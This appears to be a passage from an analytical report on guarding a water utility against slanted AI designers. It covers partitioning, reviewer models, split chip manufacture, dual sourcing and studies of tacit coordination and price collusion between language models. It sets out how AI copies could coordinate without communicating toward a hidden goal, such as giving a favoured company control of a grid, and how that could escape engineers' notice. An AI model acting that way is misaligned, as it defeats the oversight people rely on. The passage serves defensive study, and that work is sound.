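These rules depend on vendors not colluding. Sun and colleagues assume they don't, and infer that two vendors' cores won't contain the same Trojan. The assumption is plausible for rival companies, because they would have to plan the sabotage together. It is much less plausible for AI designers, which can share a slant without anyone planning it, so the utility should apply the rules to lineages instead of companies. Even then, the rules will probably help much more against errors and tampering than against slant.

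### Splitting manufacture between factories

Chip designers may also distrust the factory. Few companies can afford an advanced factory of their own, and an outside factory that makes the whole chip can copy the design or add a Trojan. In split manufacturing, two factories each make part of the chip, so neither has "the full picture" (*TetrisLock*, 2025). IARPA, the American intelligence research agency, ran a programme to develop the method. Its *TIC Proposers Day* slides (2011) set the goal of combining the best commercial performance with "near absolute security assurance".

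*A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) describes how to divide the making of a chip between two factories. An advanced but untrusted factory makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring. A trusted factory, which can use older technology, then adds the upper layers, so the untrusted factory never sees how everything connects. Researchers have made working test chips this way, with a performance overhead of about 5%.

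However, the untrusted factory can sometimes guess the missing wires. Design software tends to place connected components close together, so an attacker can join each loose end to the nearest plausible match. On a set of small circuits, the largest with about 3,500 gates (the basic units of logic), this method recovered 96% of the hidden connections on average. On a circuit with 847,000 gates, the best of several similar attacks recovered only about 5%. Larger circuits can still be vulnerable, though, and by 2019 attacks that used logic solvers had reconstructed the full function of a circuit with about 94,000 gates.

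One defence is to move more wires into the hidden layers. On one small circuit, this cut correct guesses from 97.8% to zero, but made the circuit 16.7% larger and raised its power use by 9.3%. Perez and Pagliarini conclude that the security of splitting a chip's manufacture between factories is "still under debate", and that researchers have tested few of the proposals on real chips, partly because competing factories rarely cooperate.

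The guessing attack suggests that even if the utility hides the overall plan from each AI designer, a designer may still infer the rest, because the other designers follow familiar conventions. Such guessing matters only if a designer has an aim that depends on knowing the whole system. A designer that picks company A out of habit will do so whether or not it knows the other parts.

Split manufacturing also requires trusting someone. Perez and Pagliarini note that it offers no protection if an insider at the design company leaks the complete circuit. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (2025) describes a version in which different factories make different parts and a trusted factory assembles them.

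### More points of entry and more joins

One objection to partitioning is that every extra designer gives attackers another way into the system. *InterPUF* (2026) argues that opportunities for attack on chips "expanded dramatically" as work moved from a single design house to outside factories, component vendors and packaging firms. An attacker who needs to corrupt only one part can pick the easiest designer to corrupt.

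Chiplets are small chips that manufacturers combine into a larger one. Knechtel and colleagues explain that chiplets from different vendors share wiring and memory, so a malicious one can spy on the others or impersonate them. It can also bypass the operating system's permissions by forging the messages that keep the chiplets' memory consistent.

Their remedy is to mount the chiplets on a base layer from a trusted factory. All communication passes through this layer, which blocks anything its rules don't allow. The monitoring reduces performance by about 4% on average. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) adds that the base can also hide the connections between chiplets from their makers, as in split manufacturing.

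The utility could build something similar in software. A small program would check every message between parts, so that the archives could read the pumps' data but never send the pumps a command. A fault in the archives would then stay there. The utility would still have to trust whoever wrote the checking program, but that program could be short enough for the engineers to write themselves or prove correct. If the utility can't contain its parts this way, the objection is strong, and a single well-checked designer may be safer for anything that one bad part could ruin.

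Another objection is that parts from different designers may not fit together. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software reported thruster impulse in pound-force seconds, while another team's software read the figures as newton-seconds. Both programs could have been correct on their own. A single designer can make this mistake too, but is more likely to use the same units in both parts.

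The number of possible joins also grows faster than the number of parts. A system with n parts can have up to n(n − 1)/2 joins, which is three for three parts and 45 for ten. A utility that splits its system into a few large parts with little traffic between them will have fewer joins to check, but each designer will control more of the system. Some mismatches are useful because they show the engineers that the interface was unclear. But the acceptance criteria need to cover the assembled system as well as each part, or the engineers won't find the mismatches until the pumps are running.

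### Mixing the measures

The utility could duplicate only the parts that can harm the whole system, along with early choices such as the message service, and divide the rest among the designers. If 20 of its 200 changes were critical and three designers each wrote all 20, the utility would pay for 240 designs. Dividing everything would take 200, and having three designers write everything would take 600. In the earlier example, majority choice would cut the chance of slant in each critical change from 10% to 2.8%, while the chance in each of the other changes would stay at 10%.

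A team at the US defence industry association NDIA evaluated a related compromise for chips, among other methods (NDIA, 2017). Called "functional disaggregation", it divides a chip into two or more pieces to limit how much of it needs a trusted factory.

The utility could also rotate designers from one job to the next, so that no single designer makes every free choice in the pump controls over two years. For chips, *Dynamic FPGA Detection and Protection of Hardware Trojan* (2017) proposes switching between at least two versions of the same block while the chip is running, to reduce the chance that a Trojan causes a malfunction.

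Rotation would also provide a comparison that partitioning lacks. Suppose the utility assigns its changes at random among three designers, so that each makes 200 of the 600 free choices. One picks company A 60% of the time and the other two pick it 50% of the time. The ten-point gap is about 2.3 standard deviations, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence than the gap of almost five standard deviations from comparing all 600 choices with a known baseline. Carry-over would weaken the evidence further, because each designer inherits the previous designer's choices. Rotation also lets every designer work on every part, so it is a poor fit for parts where one bad change could be disastrous.

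The utility could also have one AI model write each change and another review it. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of having a slant, and a reviewer without one always notices a slant in the other's work. A slant would then get through only if both models had one, which would happen 1% of the time if their slants were independent and 6.4% of the time if the slants had a correlation of 0.6.

Real reviewers would miss more than that, since a slant barely shows in a single change. If an even-handed reviewer caught only half of the slanted designers, the 1% would rise to 5.5%. Giving the reviewer the running totals across all changes should help. A slanted reviewer could also push the system towards company A by rejecting every design that doesn't use it. It would be safer to let the reviewer raise objections and have the engineers decide which designs to reject.

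## Coordination between designers that never communicate

A utility that divides its system among several AI designers can keep them from exchanging messages, but they may still make matching choices. Suppose the designer of the pump controls and the designer of the alarms each pick a time for a nightly restart. Both pick midnight because it is the obvious choice. Each part passes its acceptance criteria, but every night the pumps restart while the alarms are off.

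### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes asking students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't arrange it beforehand. Any time and place would work if both people chose it. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. An option that stands out in this way is called a focal point, and matching someone's choice without communicating is called tacit coordination.

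A focal point doesn't have to be better than the alternatives. If two people win a prize for naming the same side of a coin, most say heads, though tails would work just as well. Winning a prize for naming different sides is harder, because neither person can tell which side to leave for the other. If at least one of them chooses at random, with an equal chance of each option, they will differ half the time with a coin and 90% of the time with ten options, whatever the other person does. A utility that wants two similar designers to differ is giving them this harder problem.

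### Three ways to make the same choice

Both designers might pick midnight out of shared habit, because they learned from code that restarts at midnight. Each might instead predict that the other will pick midnight and choose it to match. Or they might have agreed on midnight, which is collusion in the ordinary sense.

| Cause of the match | What an observer would see | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
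| Shared habit | The same choice whether or not a designer knows about the other one | Designers with different habits |
| Prediction | Choices that change when a designer learns it has a partner to match | Less knowledge of the partner, or no reason to match |
| Agreement | Messages, or a bargain in which each designer gives something up in return | Cutting the channel between them |

Matching designs can come from habit, prediction or agreement, and a single pair looks the same in all three cases, so the engineers would have to repeat the work under different conditions. Suppose a designer picks midnight in 60 of 100 runs when its instructions mention nobody else. If it still picks midnight about 60 times after the engineers ask it to match a partner, habit alone explains the choice. If the number rises to 90, the designer is probably predicting its partner's choice. The engineers would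 have to look for an agreement in the designers' messages and records, because neither count would reveal one.

### Questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city's set has 14 questions, each with a short list of answers. The answers to one question are Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening.

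Under the "pick" instruction, players chose any answer they liked. Under "guess", they tried to guess a partner's choice, and under "coordinate", both partners tried to give the same answer. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

The coordination index is the probability that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. If n players answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, then:

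CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose ten people answer the question about times. Six choose Saturday night, two choose Friday lunchtime, one chooses Sunday night and one chooses Monday morning. The index is (6 × 5 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9) = 32/90, or about 0.36. Multiplying this by the number of options, five, gives a normalised index of about 1.8. The normalised index averages 1 when people choose at random and is 5 when they all choose the same option.

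A pooled group of seven models from different families matched more often than people did under "pick". Their lead narrowed under "guess" and "coordinate", and people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions. Models from a single family matched more often than the mixed group. The table gives average normalised scores for people and two model families.

| Instruction | Amsterdam: people | Amsterdam: Llama | Amsterdam: Qwen | Nottingham: people | Nottingham: Llama | Nottingham: Qwen |
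|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Aharon and colleagues also write that people still beat single families on the Nottingham questions under "guess" and "coordinate". These averages don't fit this claim well, since Llama scored higher than people in both cases, so the human advantage in Nottingham is clear only against the mixed group.

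The change in scores from "pick" to "coordinate" is more informative than which group scored highest. People's scores rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, while neither model family's score rose by more than 0.29. Most of the models' matching was therefore already present when they were only asked to pick, which suggests that they matched because they are similar more than because they used a strategy.

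One question offered a choice between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People scored 1.46 when picking and 4.33 when coordinating, because most of them switched to money. The models scored 2.80 when picking and 2.71 when coordinating.

More reasoning didn't help either. When GPT-oss-120B reasoned more, it often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list, which is a poor way to match a partner when the order is random.

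Models can also have focal points that people would miss. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. If two AI designers shared a preference like this, an engineer reviewing their work might not notice anything unusual about the option they both chose.

### What happens when matching pays

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found clearer signs of prediction. They asked 301 people and 16 models to name a city, a colour, a flower and nine other things, with no list to choose from. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for matching a partner, and others for differing. The models were merely told there would be a reward. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

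| Players | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two runs of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models said "1" only 5.8% of the time when asked for any positive number, but 78.8% of the time when they had to match a partner. They must have been choosing an answer they expected others to choose, because a habit of saying "1" can't explain the difference.

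Even so, different models matched 36% of the time without a reward and 52% of the time with one. This comparison may overstate the role of habit, because only the models offered a reward were told to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the version without a reward, different models matched only 26% of the time. Habit therefore seems to account for roughly half to two-thirds of the matching between different models.

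The models varied widely. Gemma 3 27B matched itself more than 90% of the time under every instruction, even when it should have differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched itself 61% of the time without an incentive, 85% when matching was rewarded and 12% when differing was rewarded. The weaker response in Aharon and colleagues' experiment may come from the models they used, or from the shuffled lists, which encourage models to choose by position. Ballestero and colleagues collected their main data in November 2025, so today's models may well be better at predicting each other.

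### Recognising a partner of the same kind

A designer should be able to predict its partner more easily if it knows the partner is a copy of itself. So far, this knowledge seems to have little effect. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised matching by 1.7 percentage points when matching was rewarded and lowered it by 2.0 points when differing was rewarded.

It's also unclear how well a model can recognise its own kind without being told. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three earlier studies. One found that models could sometimes tell their own text from other text, another found no consistent ability to do so, and the third found that some models did clearly better than chance. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that several leading models didn't consistently recognise their own output, though it suggests that companies may have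 deliberately trained this ability away.

Models that grade work tend to favour their own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias was stronger when the grader correctly identified the work as its own, especially on a coding benchmark. However, recognition may not be the cause. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may simply rate a certain style highly and also write in it.

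The same paper reports that models linked positive words with their own names and companies, and that this preference followed whatever identity the researchers assigned them, even a false one. The utility can therefore remove one source of bias fairly easily by not telling designers or reviewers which model wrote what.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

The most developed research on tacit coordination between AI systems concerns prices. In this research, the competitive price is what sellers charge in a single round when each maximizes its own profit given the others' prices. The monopoly price is what one owner of all the firms would charge.

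Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating. The agents saw past prices but couldn't send messages. The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, one that repeated the profit goal and one that mentioned that lower prices sell more. Prices settled above the competitive level under both versions and were higher under the first.

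The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and the average price in the last 50 rounds was about 1.79. At a unit cost of 1.00, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93.

Pricing agents seem to coordinate partly because they predict that cutting prices would bring retaliation. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, its next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. This is only some evidence of prediction, because the effect is small and the researchers also erased the agent's other notes, which could have affected the price.

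*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether mixing models prevents high prices. Four firms used cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in various combinations. The table shows what share of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing the firms captured on average.

| Models in the market | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
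| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% |
| One of each | 2% |

Mixing had no significant effect overall. Gemini and Claude together did better than either alone, and profits in the market with one of each were close to competitive levels. This last result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of mixtures tested. GPT's score was negative because its prices mostly drifted so high that customers stopped buying, not because they were low.

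Some of the high prices look more like habit than strategy. Gemini agents opened at exactly 3.00 in all 220 cases, although the monopoly price was only 2.05. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the agents coordinated on 3.00 as a focal point and stayed there, which they described as a stable cooperative arrangement. The firms in those markets earned less than half of what they would have earned under ordinary competition.

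Differences in sellers' goals and data matter more than differences in model size. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two agents with long-term goals charged 22% more than the competitive price. The increase fell to 10% when one of them cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices. It was still 21% when a larger model was paired with a smaller one, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Three sellers raised prices by 36%, but five raised them by only 3%.

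The way a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical products. Agents that saw the full price history and posted a price every round could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries and updated their pricing only every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. Most standard learning algorithms also ended up pricing competitively.

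Critics question whether results like these amount to collusion. Lee recounts that some researchers argue older pricing algorithms kept prices high only because they hadn't explored enough alternatives. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. Fish and colleagues use a broad definition that covers any learning algorithm that produces prices above the competitive level without being designed to, so a shared habit could meet it.

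Some evidence comes from real markets. A study of German petrol stations found that profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Lee cites this study, as do Keppo and colleagues.

These sellers see each other's moves hundreds of times and can respond, whereas two AI designers working separately on one job get no such feedback. But if the utility lets its designers read each other's finished work across 200 changes, their position becomes more like the sellers'.

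### Two halves of a grid

Suppose a country assigns the control software for the northern half of its electricity grid to one copy of a model and the software for the southern half to another copy, and the two never communicate. Each half has batteries that supply power when a power station fails. The batteries disconnect to prevent damage if the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz, falls too far. The acceptance criteria allow any cut-off from 48.5 to 49.5 hertz, and both copies choose 49 because it is a round number.

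Each half passes its tests, which assume that the other half is working normally. Then a large fault pulls the whole grid down to 49 hertz, and all the batteries disconnect when the country needs them most, although neither copy aimed to cause a blackout or took the other into account. If the southern cut-off had been 48.7 hertz, half of the batteries would have stayed on.

Now suppose that each copy's goal is for company A to control the grid, and that A needs both halves to do so. Each copy can reason that the other faces the same decision and will probably reach the same answer, so both choose A. An engineer who saw only the designs couldn't distinguish this from a habit of choosing A. The engineer could tell one copy that a human team is designing the other half and see whether its choice changes. A copy that chose A out of habit would probably do so again, but one that was relying on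 the other copy to choose A might switch, unless it suspected a test.

### The argument in four premises

The general worry is that separate AI designers could reinforce one another without communicating. The argument goes:

1. The designers have similar dispositions.
2. They face free choices in which one option stands out.
3. Each can predict what the other will choose.
4. Their choices add up to something that neither part has alone.

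The first premise is clearly true of copies but much less certain for models from different companies. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, two different models gave different answers 64% of the time when they had no incentive, and Lee's four models priced very differently. A utility that uses unrelated models therefore has some protection, though less than it would get from two people, who gave different answers 86% of the time.

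Real design decisions may also have fewer focal points than the experiments suggest. A model asked to name a flower can only go by what comes to mind, but a designer choosing a restart time can consider when demand for water is lowest and when staff are on duty. If the two parts have different needs, good reasoning should lead to different choices. This objection is weaker for details that nobody has a reason to care about, because designers are likely to choose a default or a round number.

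Models are still unreliable at predicting each other's choices, and they also need a reason to match them. The researchers supplied that reason in the experiments, but a designer working on pump controls gains nothing from making the same choice as the designer of the alarms unless it has some wider aim. The battery failure, however, required no prediction. Without the third premise, the argument still gives reason to worry about accidents, but not about designers working together towards a goal.

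The fourth premise fails for many matching choices. Parts that use the same date format are easier to connect, and parts that use the same warning colour are easier to read. A match can do harm only if the choices interact, and tests of the whole system may reveal the problem before it does. Prices clearly do interact. In Lee's market, a seller who charges 1.50 while three rivals charge the monopoly price earns 0.34 per round, and each rival earns 0.08. If all four charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20.

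Designers' choices can reinforce each other without being the same. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms divided up the markets for several products without communicating. An observer who only counted matching choices would have missed this.

### Making designers differ

The simplest remedy is for people to set an arbitrary convention. The grid's engineers could assign a cut-off of 49 hertz to the north and 48.7 to the south, and the utility could restart its pumps at two and its alarms at four. This takes almost no effort and doesn't depend on what the models would have chosen. It works only for choices someone has noticed, so the engineers should first look for settings that appear in more than one part.

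They could also ask each designer to choose at random, but models do this imperfectly. Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Two runs of the same model gave the same answer 12% of the time, and runs of two different models did so 3% of the time. For important settings, it would be safer for a person to make the draw.

Asking designers to differ also reduces matching, especially between different models. In the same study, it cut matching from 36% to 8% between different models and from 58% to 27% between copies of the same model. But a designer trying to differ may choose a worse option, so this suits choices where the options are about equally good.

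Varying the designers' context has had mixed results. Giving models the backgrounds of different people made copies of a model behave somewhat more like people, but it didn't make different models differ more. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, a real difference in information had a much larger effect. The utility could give each designer only the documents it needs for its part, as long as both still know how the parts connect.

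A rule against coordinating is less promising. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which an instruction not to collude did not reduce collusion between AI firms, but outside enforcement did. Such a rule would help even less against a shared habit, because a designer that picks midnight without thinking about the others isn't breaking it.

The engineers can check for the remaining matches by running each designer 20 times on the same setting and calculating how often the designers' choices agree. If the choices often agree, the next step is to test the assembled system with a fault that affects every part at once, such as a fall in frequency across the whole grid.

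## Dual sourcing of designs

Dual sourcing means keeping two suppliers able to provide the same component. It can limit an AI designer's influence even if nobody compares designs, because the water utility can stop buying from that designer. How much this protects the utility depends on what the second supplier provides.

A second maker builds the same design as the first, usually under licence, while a second design is a different solution to the same problem by a different designer.

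| Event at the utility | Second maker of the same design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| The first supplier goes bankrupt or doubles its price | Helps | Helps |
| The first design contains an error | Repeats the error | May not contain it |
| The first design favours company A | Favours A too | May not favour A |

For example, if one company raised its price, the utility could switch to another that hosts the same open-weight model, but any tendency the model had to choose company A would remain after the switch.

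### Intel's licensed copies

IBM chose Intel's 8088 processor for its first personal computer, which went on sale in 1981. To secure its supply, IBM told Intel to license the design to other manufacturers. Intel's rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) signed a second-source agreement with Intel in 1982. This protected buyers if Intel couldn't deliver enough chips, but it didn't protect them from flaws in Intel's design, because a licensed copy has the same flaws as the original.

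AMD also depended on Intel for each new design, and the agreement required AMD to offer parts of equal value in return. Tech Monitor reported that Intel later asked an arbitrator to end AMD's right to make two newer processors, the 80186 and 80286. Intel complained that AMD had supplied only one suitable part for that family, a hard-disk controller that arrived late.

Intel launched its next processor, the 80386, in 1985 and did not license it to AMD. AMD went to court in 1987 to force arbitration, and the arbitrator awarded it rights to the 80386's microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. An appeals panel cancelled the award in 1993, but the California Supreme Court restored it in *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp* (1994), nine years after the chip's launch. AMD did not offer buyers a fully separate design until 1996, when it released the K5, the first x86 processor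 it developed itself.

### Two engines for one fighter

The US Air Force bought a second design of fighter engine after relying on one, Pratt & Whitney's F100, for its F-15s and F-16s. Soon after the F100 entered service in 1974, it began to suffer stalls that forced pilots to shut it down and restart it in flight, and it wore out quickly. The Air Force wanted Pratt & Whitney to fix these problems, but the company argued that the engine met its specification, and the Air Force had no other engine to buy. The lack of an alternative had already raised its costs once, when the Navy left the programme and the renegotiated contract came to $522 million more.

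The Air Force therefore began funding a rival engine from General Electric, initially with $82.5 million from Congress and $33 million moved from another budget. But GAO, Congress's audit office, suggested in an early review that perhaps the programme should end.

The first split order, for 1985, was for 120 engines from General Electric and 40 from Pratt & Whitney. According to the business-school case *Pushing the Envelope*, Air Force Secretary Verne Orr avoided a longer commitment so that he could first see how both companies and their engines performed. An annual competition then set each company's share of the next year's purchase, as Air & Space Forces Magazine explained at the time. The Congressional Research Service (2006) dates this "Great Engine War" to 1984–1994.

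*The F-16 Common Engine Bay* describes how the F-16's manufacturer made either engine fit, which is partly why the Air Force could move orders between the companies. Having two designs also gave the Air Force a check on each designer, since a fault in one engine's design would not necessarily appear in the other.

### Whether competition repays its cost

A buyer who wants a second design pays for development twice. Splitting the orders also gives each factory less practice and fewer units over which to spread its fixed costs. The buyer has to recover these extra costs through lower prices or better products.

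Suppose each doubling of a factory's output cuts its average cost by 10%. Two factories that each build 500 engines will then have average costs about 11% higher (1 / 0.9) than one factory that builds 1,000. If developing the second engine also costs 5% of what the single factory would have charged for production, the price cut s that the buyer needs to break even is given by:

(1 / 0.9)(1 − s) + 0.05 = 1

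This gives s = 14.5%. The real figure would be higher, because the buyer pays development costs years before it saves anything and then needs spare parts and trained mechanics for two engines.

*The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm and Glennan, 1993) describes the two fighter engine development programmes as exceptionally successful and credits competition, low technical risk, experienced managers and well-designed contracts. Competition therefore seems to have helped, but the case can't show how much money it saved, because nobody knows what Pratt & Whitney would have charged without a rival.

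The same argument arose over the F-35 fighter. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine* recounts that Congress called for engine competition in the mid-1990s and later kept funding a second engine when the Pentagon tried to drop it. The Lexington Institute, a think tank, argued that developing two engines added to the programme's costs. The Pentagon cancelled the second engine in 2011, so no one found out whether it would have paid for itself.

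Dual sourcing looks more affordable with AI designers. Developers spread the cost of training a model over all their customers, so the utility doesn't have to fund the development of a second one itself. It would mainly pay to test the second designer, connect it to the utility's systems and teach engineers to work with it. Replacing what the first designer has already built would cost more, if the utility later chose to do so.

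### How the option to leave limits influence

A supplier with no rival can charge up to what its work is worth to the buyer. With a second supplier available, the most it can charge without losing the customer is roughly:

p₁ = p₂ + S / T

Here p₂ is the second supplier's yearly price, S is the one-off cost of switching and T is the number of years over which the buyer spreads that cost. If the second designer charges $110,000 a year and switching costs $60,000, a utility spreading that cost over three years would pay the first designer up to $130,000 a year.

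The same limit applies to slant. If the first designer charges $100,000, its slant can cost the utility up to $30,000 a year in extra fees or lost flexibility before leaving makes sense. Cheaper switching lowers that limit. The utility can decide to leave without examining any designs, for example because its cloud bill has doubled or the designer refuses a job. A developer that loses customers this way also has a reason to retrain its model, even if the slant began as a habit of the model.

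However, the utility won't switch designers over a slant that nobody notices, and switching doesn't undo earlier choices. In the earlier example, the slanted designer gave company A 360 of the 600 free choices, 60 more than an even-handed one would have. Replacing it with an even-handed designer after 100 of the 200 changes would reduce that surplus to 30. If half of the replacement's choices followed the pattern of the existing system, the surplus would fall only to 45.

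### Keeping the second supplier useful

A customer can credibly threaten to leave only if the second supplier can do the current work. AMD's right to copy older chips was worth less once customers wanted the 80386. Similarly, an AI designer that could handle the utility's alarms two years ago may not be able to handle its pump controls today, so the engineers need to retest it on recent jobs.

The second supplier also needs real orders. An engine factory without orders loses its skilled workers. An AI developer won't lose its abilities if one utility stops buying, but the utility's engineers may forget how to instruct that designer and check its work. Regular orders also reveal problems that a trial job wouldn't.

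The second designer also shouldn't have been distilled from the first one's output, because that brings it closer to being a second maker of the same design. The utility can make this problem worse by customising the second designer with its archive of the first one's changes. The second designer will have to read some of that code to take over, but it doesn't need to learn its general habits from that code.

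### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to drop an AI supplier because of how much control it had. The Pentagon had asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the company that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". Three days later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

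This account comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August 2026. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's influence over its models was a security risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the judges cited restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

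The law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system, and the two judges in the majority decided that this doesn't require a bad motive. What mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. CCIA objects that the ruling treats openly stated licence terms as a security threat. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on similar grounds, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

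Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The case shows that having other suppliers makes it easier for a buyer to reject one supplier's terms, though leaving that supplier can take time. The Treasury removed Claude within about a week, but the Pentagon gave its own departments 180 days. Lin's order doesn't cover how well the replacements worked. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that in May officials were defending the blacklisting in court while still working out how to adopt Anthropic's newest model, Mythos.

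The dispute was about restrictions that Anthropic had stated openly, so the case is not evidence that Claude's designs have a hidden slant. A Pentagon memo did warn of "hidden biases or backdoors", but Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Any bias would therefore have to enter during training, as a designer's slant would. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Switching to another company's model would end the disagreement over terms, but the Pentagon would have just as much reason to worry about hidden biases.

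Leaving a supplier is also different from blacklisting it. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, and dual sourcing requires only that freedom. A ban that extends to contractors works against dual sourcing because it leaves them with one fewer designer to compare or switch to.

A buyer's ability to switch designers can weaken a designer's good influence as well as its bad influence. Anthropic regarded its two remaining restrictions as safety measures, and the Pentagon could refuse them more easily because it had other vendors. A water company that wanted to hide pollution could drop a designer that insisted on accurate records. Dual sourcing gives power to the buyer, so whether it benefits the public depends partly on what the buyer wants.

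### How often AI buyers switch

Many large companies already buy from several AI developers. JPMorgan's internal portal, built for more than 200,000 employees, can switch between outside models so that the bank is not "beholden to any one model provider". *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) gives this example and reports that the share of enterprises using three or more model families rose from 68% to 81% in about a year. But only 11% of teams changed provider in roughly the same period. If that rate held for two years and applied equally to every team, about 79% of teams would not switch in that time (0.89²), so the utility would probably still have its first designer at change 200.

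A company can use several models without dual sourcing. If it uses one model for code and another for legal documents, it may have no tested replacement for either. On the other hand, a low switching rate doesn't prove that buyers are stuck. Few customers will need to switch if suppliers keep their prices and terms reasonable because customers could leave.

Switching seems more common where it is easy. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Apps there often used several models at once, and some new models drew much of their demand from rivals. In a small survey of people who use AI chat assistants, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 82.4% used two or more. About 31% of the Claude users had switched to it from another main assistant, compared with 9% of the ChatGPT users. However, asking a different chatbot a question takes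 almost no effort, so these figures are weak evidence of how readily people would replace the designer of a pump system.

One objection to dual sourcing is that buyers will drift back to whichever supplier is best. There is some evidence of this from OpenRouter, where customers can easily switch between models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025, in which closed models handled about 80% of the text even though they cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well. The extra performance may well have been worth the price to those customers, but if every buyer reasons this way, the second supplier will get few orders.

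The utility could resist this drift by guaranteeing each designer a quarter of the work and letting them compete for the other half. If the second designer's work is worth 10% less, the utility loses 2.5% of the total value by giving it a quarter of the changes. The guarantee weakens the competition somewhat because neither designer can lose everything, so it should lapse if a designer fails its regular tests.

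The engineers could also hand one small part of the first designer's system to the second designer each year and record how long the handover takes. That would give them a realistic estimate of S, the cost of switching, before they needed to threaten to leave the first designer.

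## Interface standards and interchangeable components

Switching from one AI designer to another is easy only if their components are interchangeable, meaning that one can replace the other without changes to the rest of the system. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) gives the example of household appliances, which plug into the same wall socket whatever their brand.

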